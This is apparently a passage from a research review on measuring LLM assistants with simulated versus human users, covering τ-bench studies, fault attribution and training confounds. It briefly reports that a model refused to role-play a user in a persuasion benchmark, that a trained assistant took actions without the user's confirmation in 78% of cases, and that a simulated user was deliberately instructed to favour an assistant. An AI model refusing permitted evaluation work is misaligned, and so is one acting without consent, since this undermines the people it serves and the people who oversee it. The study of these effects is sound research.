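Jain and Sandhu also report that a user's fidelity correlates at 0.955 with the average length of its conversations and at 0.594 with the task reward. Each correlation uses seven points, one per user, and the 95% intervals overlap considerably, running from about 0.72 to 0.99 for length and from −0.29 to 0.93 for reward. The link with length is also partly built in, because the assistant needs more turns to question a user that waits to be asked.

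Improving a user's conduct can raise or lower the assistant's score. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users an explicit agenda of unfinished items, which the user model updates with a few fixed commands. Qwen3-235B was the assistant and also judged the users. The agenda improved the conduct of all six user models in retail and airline tasks. In retail, the assistant's success rate rose with every user, by 1.5 to 21.2 points. In airline, it fell with four of the six, by up to 5.2 points. Changes of that size on 50 tasks could be chance, but the airline results show no sign of the gain seen in retail. A lower score after such a change doesn't mean that the user got worse, since the old user may have been succeeding through shortcuts.

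### The 17-point drop with UserLM-8b

GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6 with a GPT-4o user to 57.4 with UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues attribute the fall to UserLM-8b's realism. In their view, it varies its wording, pace and choice of information much as real users do, and the assistant struggles with this variation. Each simulated user had ten conversations on each of 65 tasks, which were math word problems and short Python programs. A conversation counted as a success if any of the assistant's attempted solutions was correct.

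The results for the two kinds of task suggest a more specific cause. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Mathematics, GPT-4o as user | Mathematics, UserLM-8b as user | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's success | 85 | 46 | 70 | 63 |
| Task information the user conveyed | 97.1 | 76.5 | 79.1 | 76.6 |
| Conversations with added demands | 0.5 | 40.2 | 1.1 | 45.5 |

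The overall averages imply about 20 mathematics tasks and 45 programming tasks, so mathematics accounts for roughly 12 of the 17 points. Mathematics is also where UserLM-8b conveyed much less of the task than GPT-4o did. Every fact in these problems was needed to solve them, but at most 76.5% of the conversations can have contained all the facts. The true share was probably much lower, because a conversation that lacks one fact out of five still counts as 80% complete. An assistant usually can't solve a word problem with a number missing, however well it copes with realistic users.

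In programming, the assistant's success was only 7 points lower with UserLM-8b, although that user added demands in nearly half of the conversations. Both users conveyed about the same share of the task, so the drop was due almost entirely to UserLM-8b's added demands, unusual wording and uneven pace. These may have lowered success more in mathematics, where an invented condition can change the answer.

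The researchers also filtered UserLM-8b's messages, but not GPT-4o's. They prevented messages from starting with "I", "You" or "Here", stopped the model from ending the conversation, and discarded exact repetitions and messages of fewer than three or more than 25 words. They set the upper limit because UserLM-8b's longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. Some of the slow, piecemeal style the assistant faced therefore came from the filter, not from the real conversations in the training data. The filter may also have removed facts that the model never repeated.

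No people attempted the 65 tasks, so it is unclear which score, 57.4 or 74.6, is closer to what GPT-4o would get with real users. Zhou and colleagues did include people in their Sim2Real study, and they reached a different conclusion about models like UserLM-8b. Their assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of customer-service tasks with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose models simulating the user, up to 77.8%, and lower with all four models trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to these four models' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. For example, UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

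They support this interpretation with the study's index of similarity to people, on which UserLM-8b scored 62.0, the best simulator 76.0, and people compared with one another 92.7. This evidence is indirect because the index measures resemblance to people, not how well a simulator follows instructions. The index also failed to detect any of the ten deliberate faults in the tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues.

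Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, provide more direct evidence by sorting failures according to their cause. GPT-5.2 was again the assistant, and the comparison with people used 483 conversations from the customer-service study. A language model assigned each failed conversation to the user, the assistant or the test environment. The adjusted success rate leaves out failures caused by the user or the environment:

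$$\text{adjusted success}=\frac{n_S}{n_S+n_A}$$

n_S is the number of successes and n_A is the number of failures caused by the assistant. The general-purpose models in the table used the benchmark's standard prompt to play the user.

| User | Success, % | Share of failures caused by the user, % | Adjusted success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 21 | 75 |
| UserLM-8b | 22 | 75 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70 | 29 | 81 |
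| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 35 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40 | 9 | 84 |

The assistant's success rate was 39 points lower with UserLM-8b than with people, but the adjusted rate was only 5 points lower. Out of 100 conversations with UserLM-8b, about 59 failed because of the user and 9 because of the assistant. With people, the figures were about 8 and 20. UserLM-8b's low score in customer service is therefore a poor measure of the assistant. The success rate with GPT-5.4 mini, which had no training as a user simulator, was much closer to the rate with people.

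In the last two rows, the assistant had the same success rate with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but it caused roughly 35 failures per 100 conversations with Llama and 8 with Gemini. By elimination, nearly half of the conversations with Gemini must have failed because of the environment, a category that includes reaching the turn limit. A simulated user that never finishes can make a conversation reach that limit, so the user may have caused some of these failures.

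Naous and colleagues didn't use customer-service role-play, so these figures don't show what happened in their tests. Gul and colleagues, two of whom also worked on UserLM-8b, tested the model on requests from ordinary chatbot conversations. On average it conveyed 64.2% of the required information, but the share fell from 88% for requests with a single part to 47% for those with seven. They warn that an assistant can appear to fail because the simulator left out requirements.

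Real users conveyed 96.0% of the requirements by the same measure, but that comparison is unfair to the simulators. Gul and colleagues extracted the requirements from the real users' own conversations, so those users had mentioned nearly all of them. The 96.0% doesn't measure how often people leave out necessary facts when someone else sets the task.

The realism explanation is therefore weakest for mathematics, where missing facts can account for much of the drop, but it could still explain the 7-point drop in programming. Gul and colleagues' newer model, UserLM-2.0, could provide a better test. It conveys 88.0% of the required information and passes as human in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 50.2% for UserLM-8b. If GPT-4o still scored far below 74.6 on the same 65 tasks with UserLM-2.0 as the user, missing information would be a less likely explanation.

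### A procedure for attributing a change

The first step is to check the user's conduct in every conversation, including the successful ones, because a user that breaks its instructions can also make a task easier. The criteria should come from the user's written instructions, and the grader should not know which user it is grading or whether the assistant passed. If the user has tools, a program should check its actions. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues separately check whether the user maintained each of its requirements and whether the finished work satisfied it. Suppose the user is required to ask for a report in French and the assistant delivers one in English. The fault is the assistant's if the user kept asking for French, but the result points to the user if it stopped asking.

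The next step is to classify the failures by source. A single label per conversation is often too crude. In one of Kantharuban and Mueller's examples, the user switched between several identities, and the assistant then disclosed another customer's orders. They labelled this the assistant's failure, although both sides had made serious mistakes. The judge in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) instead lists every error in a failed conversation, with its source, its severity and the turn where it occurred, so readers can see which side went wrong first.

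The severity of a user's errors also needs a definition. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) calls an error critical if it can prevent success even for an assistant that does everything correctly. Inventing an account number could be critical, but giving a detail too early would not be. Two annotators found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

The researcher should decide how to treat borderline cases before reading the conversations. Suppose the customer with the basic economy ticket had accepted the assistant's offer of a new booking, although the user's instructions didn't mention one. Kantharuban and Mueller blame the assistant in such cases because it proposed an action outside the task. Another researcher could reasonably blame the user for departing from its goal. If one simulated user accepts offers more readily than the other, the choice of which side to blame can alone change the conclusion.

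It also helps to check the assistant's work directly. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a new method for controlling the user reduced failed workflows from 137 to 34 out of 500. A judge found that the assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time and the right inputs 99.67% of the time, so its tool use can't explain the difference. This check doesn't cover what the assistant wrote to the user, which could still have caused confusion.

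Finally, the researcher compares the assistant's scores with the two users twice, first across all conversations and then across only those in which the user followed its instructions. If the gap disappears in the second comparison, the users' failures to follow instructions are a plausible explanation. If it remains, the users' manner may be affecting the assistant.

The second comparison can be misleading, because it selects conversations after the fact. Suppose the assistant succeeds in 60 of 100 conversations with each of two users. The first user never breaks its instructions, but the second breaks them by giving up in 20 of the 40 conversations that the assistant has already ruined. Removing those 20 leaves 60 successes out of 80, or 75%, so the second user looks 15 points easier although the assistant did equally well with both.

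Selection can also change the mix of tasks. If a user breaks its instructions mostly on difficult tasks, the remaining conversations will be on easier ones. Comparing the users only on tasks where both have conversations without a breach removes this difference, but the result applies only to those tasks. Rerunning a conversation until the user behaves correctly is another form of selection. Shim and colleagues did this and found that their checker sometimes failed to recognise "Wi-Fi" as a mention of the internet. Such a checker rejects some good conversations because of the user's choice of words.

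Kantharuban and Mueller point out that their adjusted success rates compare separately selected samples. For UserLM-8b, the adjusted rate of 70% assumes that the excluded conversations would have succeeded as often as the rest if the user and the environment had worked properly. The rate would be 22% if none of the excluded conversations would have succeeded, and about 91% if all of them would have. Reporting this range with the adjusted rate shows how much the result depends on the assumption.

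A small additional experiment can avoid most of the problem. The researcher copies a conversation up to the user's first breach, then continues one copy with the original message and another with a corrected one, several times each. Both copies have the same task and history, so the difference in their success rates measures the effect of the breach. Bao and colleagues used this approach when they restored text that their masking had removed. Omissions are harder to test this way, because a user that never mentions a constraint has no single faulty message to correct. The researcher can instead add the missing constraint at the last point where the assistant could still have acted on it.

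## Putting people in the user's place

Correcting a message and rerunning the conversation can show why two simulated users led to different scores, but not which score is closer to the one people would have produced. Testing more simulators doesn't answer that question either, since they may agree only because they share the same habits.

People can supply the missing reference by taking the simulated user's place while the assistant, tasks and scoring stay the same. With H for people, the error of simulated user j with assistant i is

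$$S_{ij}-S_{iH}$$

Two groups of researchers collected such a reference for τ-bench and published their results in early 2026.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants read the instructions for a task, played the customer in a chat with GPT-5.2, ended it when they thought the task was finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, making 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 also did these tasks with 31 language models as the user.

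GPT-5.2's success rate was 63.6% with people and 77.8% with the easiest simulator. Luck probably explains some of this 14-point gap, because it usually inflates the highest of 31 averages. But with three runs of 165 tasks, luck would add only about 4 points on average, so most of the gap is real.

The participants also wrote differently from GPT-4o. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. It also suggested another approach more often, with phrases such as "on second thought" or "instead" in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

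In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The assistant's attempt to identify the customer failed, and the conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o gave the same two facts in full sentences, the assistant found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns. There was only one conversation of each kind, so the failed lookup may have been due to chance.

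Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by volunteering information, staying cooperative when the assistant makes mistakes and never becoming truly frustrated. This plausibly explains the higher scores with most general-purpose models, but the experiment did not test which of these behaviors affected success.

### What goes into the User-Sim Index

To summarize how closely a simulator resembles people, the researchers calculate a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

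$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+(1-\text{ECE})\times100+\text{Eval}}{6}$$

The four D scores describe behavior: communication style, how the user gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures, such as the share of very short messages. If a measure is m for the simulator and h for people, its score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(m,h)}{m+h}$$

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. For very short messages, GPT-4o's score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. Because the formula depends on the ratio of the two values, small differences in rare behaviors can affect the score as much as large differences in common ones. A simulator that never asks for clarification scores 0 on that measure even if people ask for it in only 0.8% of their messages.

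Eval describes how closely a model's survey ratings match people's. ECE, the *expected calibration error*, compares the assistant's success rates with simulated users and with people after sorting the tasks by difficulty:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b w_b\,\bigl|p_{\text{sim}}(b)-p_{\text{human}}(b)\bigr|$$

Here w_b is the weight of difficulty level b, and the two p's are the success rates at that level. An overestimate at one level can't cancel an underestimate at another, so the ECE is never smaller than the difference between the two overall success rates. Zhou and colleagues adapted the measure from Seshadri and colleagues.

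The table shows the six components for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 simulators, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 38.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 73.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.0 |
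| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 43.6 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| Success rates, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **61.9** |

People and DeepSeek-V3.1 differ by 16.7 points on the index. Communication style accounts for 7.1 of those points, survey ratings for 3.9, and success rates for only 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched people's success rates about as well as one group of participants matched another, yet only six simulators had a lower index. GPT-4o was polite and wrote long messages, but its ECE was 9.6 points, so the assistant's overall success rate with it was within 9.6 points of the rate with people. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a simulator distorts the assistant's score.

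Kantharuban and Mueller reused these human conversations and found a sharper conflict between how human a simulated user seems and how closely the assistant's success rate matches its rate with people. With the standard prompt, a judge could nearly always tell GPT-5.4 mini from a person, yet the assistant's success rate was only 9 points above its 61% with people. With personas from the PPol method, the judge did little better than guess, but the success rate fell to 39%, so the less convincing simulated user gave the better estimate.

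The human score of 97.4 for survey ratings also looks too high. It implies that ratings differed by an average of 2.6% of the scale, but one step on a five-point scale is 25%. Fewer than about one rating in nine could therefore have differed at all, even though the groups rated different conversations. If people and models were not compared in the same way on this component, 92.7 is too high a standard for the simulators.

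### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues recruited nine groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Eight groups had about 40 people each, and one had 22. Each participant worked through four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The instructions supplied the opening sentence, which gave the customer's email address, so differences in how people begin a conversation could hardly affect the result.

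The assistant succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with the American participants. The rate was 50.6% for White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were not significant.

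The 11-point gap between the two American groups is larger than the 9-point spread across the four simulated users. The success rate with people therefore depends on who takes part, just as the simulated rate depends on which model simulates the user.

The cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers selected participants by race and dialect together, and the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways. The two groups' messages were almost equal in length, at 12.6 and 12.4 words, and in politeness. The clearest difference was in the assistant's actions. In 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, it took the right kind of action but got details wrong, such as the item, compared with 25.2% for the other group. Comparing messages with the same content in both dialects would show whether the wording causes these errors.

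### Difficulty levels from five noisy runs

Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into six difficulty levels by counting GPT-4o's successes in five runs with itself as the user. The 18 tasks included three from each level. The simulated user's score came from the same five runs, so the simulated success rate was exactly 0% at the hardest level, 100% at the easiest and 50.0% overall.

Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty well. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third. The task is then recorded as having a 0% success rate, and new runs will probably look better even with the same simulated user. Similarly, the assistant passes all five runs of some tasks by luck and does worse the next time. This *regression to the mean* makes the simulation appear to underestimate success on the hardest tasks and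 overestimate it on the easiest, even if the assistant does equally well with people and with the simulated user.

The American participants had a success rate of 30.8% on the "0%" tasks and 39.0% on the "60%" tasks. We can estimate how much of these gaps comes from regression to the mean by using Sierra's published results for GPT-4o, which show how widely success rates vary between retail tasks. If the true rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions) with that spread, the averages are as follows:

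| Successes in five runs | Simulated score, % | Expected true rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 |
| 5 | 100 | 94 |

Regression to the mean therefore explains about 9 of the 30.8 points at the lowest level. The rest is too large to dismiss easily, so simulation probably underestimates success on these tasks. At the 60% level, regression explains none of the 21-point gap. But that level has only three tasks, so their true average could easily be 11 points above or below 60%, which makes the gap much less convincing.

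The calibration error for the American participants was 15.1 points. On the same assumptions, it would average about 8 points even if people and the simulated user had identical true success rates on every task, so the right baseline for the measured error is about 8 points rather than zero.

This affects the claim that simulated users represent some groups better than others. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Chance could produce an error nearly as large as the first. Much of the second follows from AAVE speakers' lower success rate, because a group averaging 39.4% must have an error of at least roughly 10 points when the simulated average is 50%. The simulated rate overestimates this group's success, but the calibration error adds little evidence beyond the success rates.

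A simple remedy is to sort the tasks with one set of runs and score the simulated user with a new set. Five new runs of 18 tasks would take 90 conversations and cost about $14 at the prices Barres and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining a task's difficulty as the assistant's average success rate across all 31 simulators. With three runs per simulator, the average covers about 90 conversations per task, and only three of them come from the simulator being evaluated. Noise still affects their calibration error, because each group of participants had only one conversation per task, or about 33 per difficulty level. Chance alone would produce an error of roughly 7 points between two such groups, close to the measured 8.1. The simulators with errors of 8 or 9 points may therefore match people's success rates better than these figures suggest.

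### Who caused the failures

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users and decided who was at fault. Kantharuban and Mueller had a language model judge fault in the conversations from the 451-person study, after a researcher reviewed its labels on three batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of failures with each cause.

| Cause | Simulated users, GPT-4o as assistant | People, GPT-4o as assistant | People, GPT-5.2 as assistant |
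|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 48.9 | 24.5 | about 52 |
| User | 40.0 | 62.2 | 21 |
| Both | 2.2 | 11.1 | not used |
| Other | 8.9 | 2.2 | about 27 |

The first two columns suggest that simulation exaggerates the assistant's share of the blame. The 24-point difference comes from comparing 22 conversations with 11, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 44 points. The difference also doesn't mean that the assistant is more careful with people, because if a participant asks for the wrong item early on, the conversation may fail before the assistant can make its own mistake.

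The two human columns differ even more, with people causing about three-fifths of the failures in one study and about one-fifth in the other. The studies also differed in their assistants, tasks and labelling. In one borderline case, Kantharuban and Mueller blame the assistant for issuing a refund without checking, although the user had falsely said that the airline had cancelled the flight.

The selection of conversations probably contributed too. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how well participants played their role and answered the survey, and kept only the conversations that passed. When they tested this filter on 51 conversations, it rejected 15, including 6 that a researcher had judged acceptable. The filter was more likely to exclude participants who ignored an instruction or invented a detail, and their conversations were probably more likely to fail. The filter may therefore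 have raised the human success rate and lowered the share of failures caused by people. Without it, the gap between people and the easiest simulators might have been wider than 14 points.

Some exclusions are reasonable, since a participant who types nonsense to collect the payment is not a useful reference. But real customers also misread things and leave out details. Reporting the success rate with and without the filter would show how much the filter changes it.

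Participants in both studies were also playing a role. Someone told to want a bamboo skateboard loses nothing if the assistant orders the wrong one, and can read the customer's details on the screen instead of remembering them. These participants are a fair comparison for a model that follows the same instructions, but they may be more or less persistent than real customers. In the larger study, they could also see traces of the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, which τ-bench doesn't show to the simulated user. Participants could have learned something from these traces that the assistant never mentioned.

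The task reward does not measure customer satisfaction, even when the users are human. In the survey, participants judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had scored as failures. Some may have missed an error because they could not see the correct outcome stored with the task. In other cases, the assistant may have solved the problem in an acceptable way that the program did not recognize.

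### A human reference belongs to one assistant

The 63.6% from the larger study is GPT-5.2's success rate with these participants. A simulator's error measured against that rate may not apply to other assistants, because the error depends partly on how the user and the assistant interact. An assistant that handles three-word messages well might do equally well with people and with the simulator, while one that needs full sentences might do much worse with people. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 14 points from every assistant's score with the easiest simulator.

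A medical experiment shows how much the effect of talking to people can vary between assistants. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to one of three assistants or to a control group that could use any other source. Participants read a medical scenario, named possible conditions and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave each assistant the full written scenario directly. The table shows how often the assistant mentioned at least one relevant condition.

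| Assistant | Given the full scenario, % | In conversation with people, % | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 17.6 |

Command R+ was the weakest of the three models when given the full scenario but had the highest rate in conversation, although its lead there is within the margin of error. Its drop was smaller than Llama 3's, and the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A correction measured with Llama 3 would therefore have substantially underestimated Command R+'s rate in conversation.

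When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients who used the same three assistants, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. With every assistant, the participants had chosen correctly less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The simulated patients also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of assistant and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. For each assistant, the simulated patients' success at naming conditions did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

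Simulated users can score assistants wrongly and still rank them correctly, if the error is the same for every assistant. *PRISM-X* (2026) provides some evidence that their rankings can be accurate. It compared how people and simulated users ranked several models by preference, in 1,855 matched trials with 497 participants. The overall model strengths calculated from the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher. The study compared preferences, however, and the results may be different for task success.

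The two τ-bench studies can't test whether simulated users rank assistants correctly, because in each study people talked to only one assistant. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a Gemini assistant, but without new participants. The ranking test proposed by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues needs a reference ranking from another source, such as human comparisons of the same assistants.

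Recordings of real users have a similar limit. In *SWE-WhatIf*, two simulators of programmers matched the real users' replies almost equally well on rewritten sessions, scoring 45.1 and 44.7 out of 100. When another assistant took over, the recordings could not directly show which simulator was right, because the real programmers had never talked to that assistant.

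## Confounds from training: when assistant and user are fitted to each other

A simulator built from recorded conversations carries traces of the assistant in them, and an assistant can carry traces of the users it trained with. Freezing the assistant's version, prompt and tools doesn't remove these traces, because they are in the model's weights. If an assistant scores 85 with one simulated user and 70 with another, the second user may be harder for every assistant. The developer may also have trained this assistant on thousands of conversations with the first. Any advantage from that training is part of the interaction γ and predates the experiment.

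### Assistants trained against a simulated user

Developers can train an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many conversations with a simulated user and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different simulated user, and kept the judges and training method the same.

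The larger Qwen2.5-14B played all the users. The "prompted user" had only instructions to act as a person with a certain goal, while the "persona user" also had a character to play, such as someone impatient. For the "learned user", Suh and colleagues trained the model further on messages that real people wrote to ChatGPT. Another version took its opening message from a real person and generated the rest.

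In the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two unnamed assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the learned user won 58.1% of comparisons against the initial model (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted user. The assistant trained with the prompted user won only 50.6% against the initial model, so its training had no detectable benefit for people.

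Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with the simulated users the others were trained with. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100, excluding the user with the real opening message.

| User in the test | Initial model | Trained with prompted user | Trained with persona user | Trained with learned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona user | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
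| Learned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Another learned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Each column compares the two users with the assistant held fixed. When the learned user replaces the prompted one, the initial model's score falls by 7.6 points, and the score of the assistant trained with the learned user falls by 6.2. The score of the assistant trained with the prompted user falls by 15.6. The two users are the same in every column, so roughly half of that last drop seems to come from the assistant's training. A researcher who tested only this assistant would greatly overestimate how difficult the learned user is for other assistants.

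The top row shows why a developer could miss the problem. When tested with the prompted user, the assistant trained with the prompted user scores 88.5 and the one trained with the learned user scores 88.7, both about 20 points above the initial model. The judges in this test also supplied the training reward, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judges reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because both assistants trained with the same judges and only one improved with people.

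The assistant trained with the learned user scored highest in every row, so the results don't show a simple home advantage, in which every assistant does best with its own partner. Each assistant came from a single training run, so the error margins, at most 0.4 points, don't include differences between runs. In other experiments, Bao and colleagues found a spread of 6.1 points across three training runs of the same configuration. The agreement with the human test makes luck a less likely explanation here, but a second training run per user would have been a better safeguard.

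The simulated user in the last row of the table is a good check for this confound, because Suh and colleagues trained it on conversations from a different period, with different assistants, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the learned user kept its lead, so it had not merely adapted to one simulator. Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants without a simulated user, having them write the next reply in 1,024 real conversations. The assistant trained with the learned user met 61.5% of the items on the conversations' checklists, compared with 53.6% for the one trained with the prompted user and 51.1% for the initial model. Suh and colleagues had kept these conversations out of the training, but took them from the same collection as the learned user's training data, so the test may favor the assistant trained with that user.

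Readers of a fixed-assistant comparison should ask which simulators the developer used in training. If the earlier version of the assistant is available, running it with both users shows how much of the gap existed before training, as in the first column of the table. If the training partners are unknown, the comparison should include users from several sources. *MIMESIS* (2026) uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot as users. One practical problem was that Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task. Each refusal counted as a zero for the assistant, although it revealed nothing about the assistant's ability.

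### A home advantage that disappeared

The smallest experiment that can measure a home advantage has two assistants and two users, with each assistant trained by one of the users. If assistant 1 trained with user 1 and assistant 2 with user 2, the combined home advantage is

$$(S_{11}-S_{21})+(S_{22}-S_{12})$$

The first bracket compares the assistants when both talk to user 1, and the second when both talk to user 2. If one assistant is generally better, its advantage raises one bracket and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels in the sum. General differences between the users cancel within each bracket, because both assistants talk to the same user. The sum therefore measures only the interaction between assistant and user.

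Bao and colleagues ran this experiment before they settled on masking users' replies. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on retail tasks with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b as the user, then tested each assistant with each user on 34 tasks, three times per task. The table gives success rates in percent after four and eight passes through the training tasks.

| Training partner | Passes | Tested with gpt-oss-20b | Tested with gpt-oss-120b |
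|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four passes, each assistant outscored the other when paired with its own training partner, by 3.9 points with gpt-oss-20b and 8.8 points with gpt-oss-120b. The combined advantage is 12.7 points, with a standard error of about 8.2 calculated from the variation between the three evaluations, so chance could easily produce it. After eight passes, the combined advantage is −3.0 points, with a standard error of about 5.0. Neither standard error includes the variation between training runs, because each assistant was trained only once.

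If the result after four passes were real, it would be a serious problem for the fixed-assistant design, because replacing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b would appear to make conversations 7.8 points easier for one assistant and 4.9 points harder for the other. Bao and colleagues reasonably conclude only that the size of the user model doesn't determine which user is easier.

Their main experiments also provide little evidence that an assistant does better with the kind of user it trained with. With 40% of the user's sentences masked, the 4B assistant trained under the same masking succeeded in 39.2% of the retail tasks, and the one trained with complete replies succeeded in 41.2%. On the ToolWOZ booking tasks, the figures were 74.8% and 74.6%, respectively.

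Training did leave a habit that the score doesn't measure. When masking removed the user's "yes" to a proposed action, the untrained assistant asked again in 74% of cases and took the action anyway in 18%. After training with a user whose replies always arrived, it took the action anyway in 78%. The task reward depends only on the final database, so the assistant loses no reward for acting without permission if the action was correct. Researchers looking for the effects of a training partner should therefore count behaviors such as asking for confirmation, as well as compare success rates.

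### Assistant and user from the same family

Models from the same developer may share training data and phrasing habits, so they might handle each other's messages unusually well even if they never trained together. Seshadri and colleagues raised this possibility because GPT-4o's success rate varied least when GPT-4o was also the user, although three runs per user are too few to rule out chance. GPT-4o's average with itself was the second lowest of the four, so there was no sign that the pairing raised its score. The experiment can't settle the matter because it tested only one assistant and doesn't show how easy GPT-4o is as a user for assistants from other families.

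*Claw-Eval* (2026) contains a more direct test. Three models served as assistants, and each also took a turn as both the simulated user and the judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an assistant passed in all three attempts.

| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as assistant | Gemini 3.1 Pro as assistant | GPT-5.4 as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
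| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0 | 34.2 | 47.4 |

Subtracting what the row and column averages predict leaves an interaction of −1.2 points for Claude paired with itself, +2.3 for Gemini and +5.0 for GPT-5.4. The percentages imply 38 tasks, so one task is worth 2.6 points and even the largest interaction amounts to less than two tasks. *Claw-Eval* replaced the user and the judge together to detect any bias toward Claude in the evaluation as a whole. The low scores in the last row could therefore mean that GPT-5.4 is a difficult user, a strict judge or both. Replacing one role at a time would separate these explanations.

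*TRACE Bench* (2026), which tests how well models play characters, changed only the simulated user. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.4 with Gemma-4-31B as the user and 92.7 with itself as the user, a change of −0.7 points. The same switch changed the other five models' scores by between −3.5 and +0.7 points, so Qwen's change was within the range of the others. *J-tau* measured how often GLM-5.2 made mistakes as a simulated user and found that the rate was no lower when the assistant was also GLM-5.2.

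An assistant's high score with a simulated user from its own model family does not by itself show a family effect, because some users are easier for every assistant. *Rufus-Air* (2026) tested four assistants from outside the Claude family with three different users in three domains of τ²-bench. In all twelve combinations of assistant and domain, the score was highest with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user. GLM-4.5-Air's success rate in retail, for example, rose from 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the user to 80.7% with Sonnet 5. If the researchers had tested only a Claude assistant, they could easily have mistaken a difference like this for a benefit of pairing models from the same family.

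These experiments make a large, general family advantage unlikely, but they are too small to rule out an advantage of a few points for a particular pair. Reading the simulated user's messages won't reliably reveal whether it favors one assistant. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instructed a simulated user to do so, their measure almost always distinguished a fully biased set of conversations from an unbiased one. When only a tenth of the conversations were replaced with biased ones, the unbiased set scored better just 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best older measure reached only 64% even with full bias.

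Adding simulated users built on other companies' models is sensible, but their errors may not be independent. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six models from four families answered survey questions as people from twelve countries. Errors common to all six accounted for 58% of the total variance in error. Answering a survey is different from holding a conversation, so the percentage may not apply to simulated users. Still, three user models that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

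### Models that have seen the benchmark

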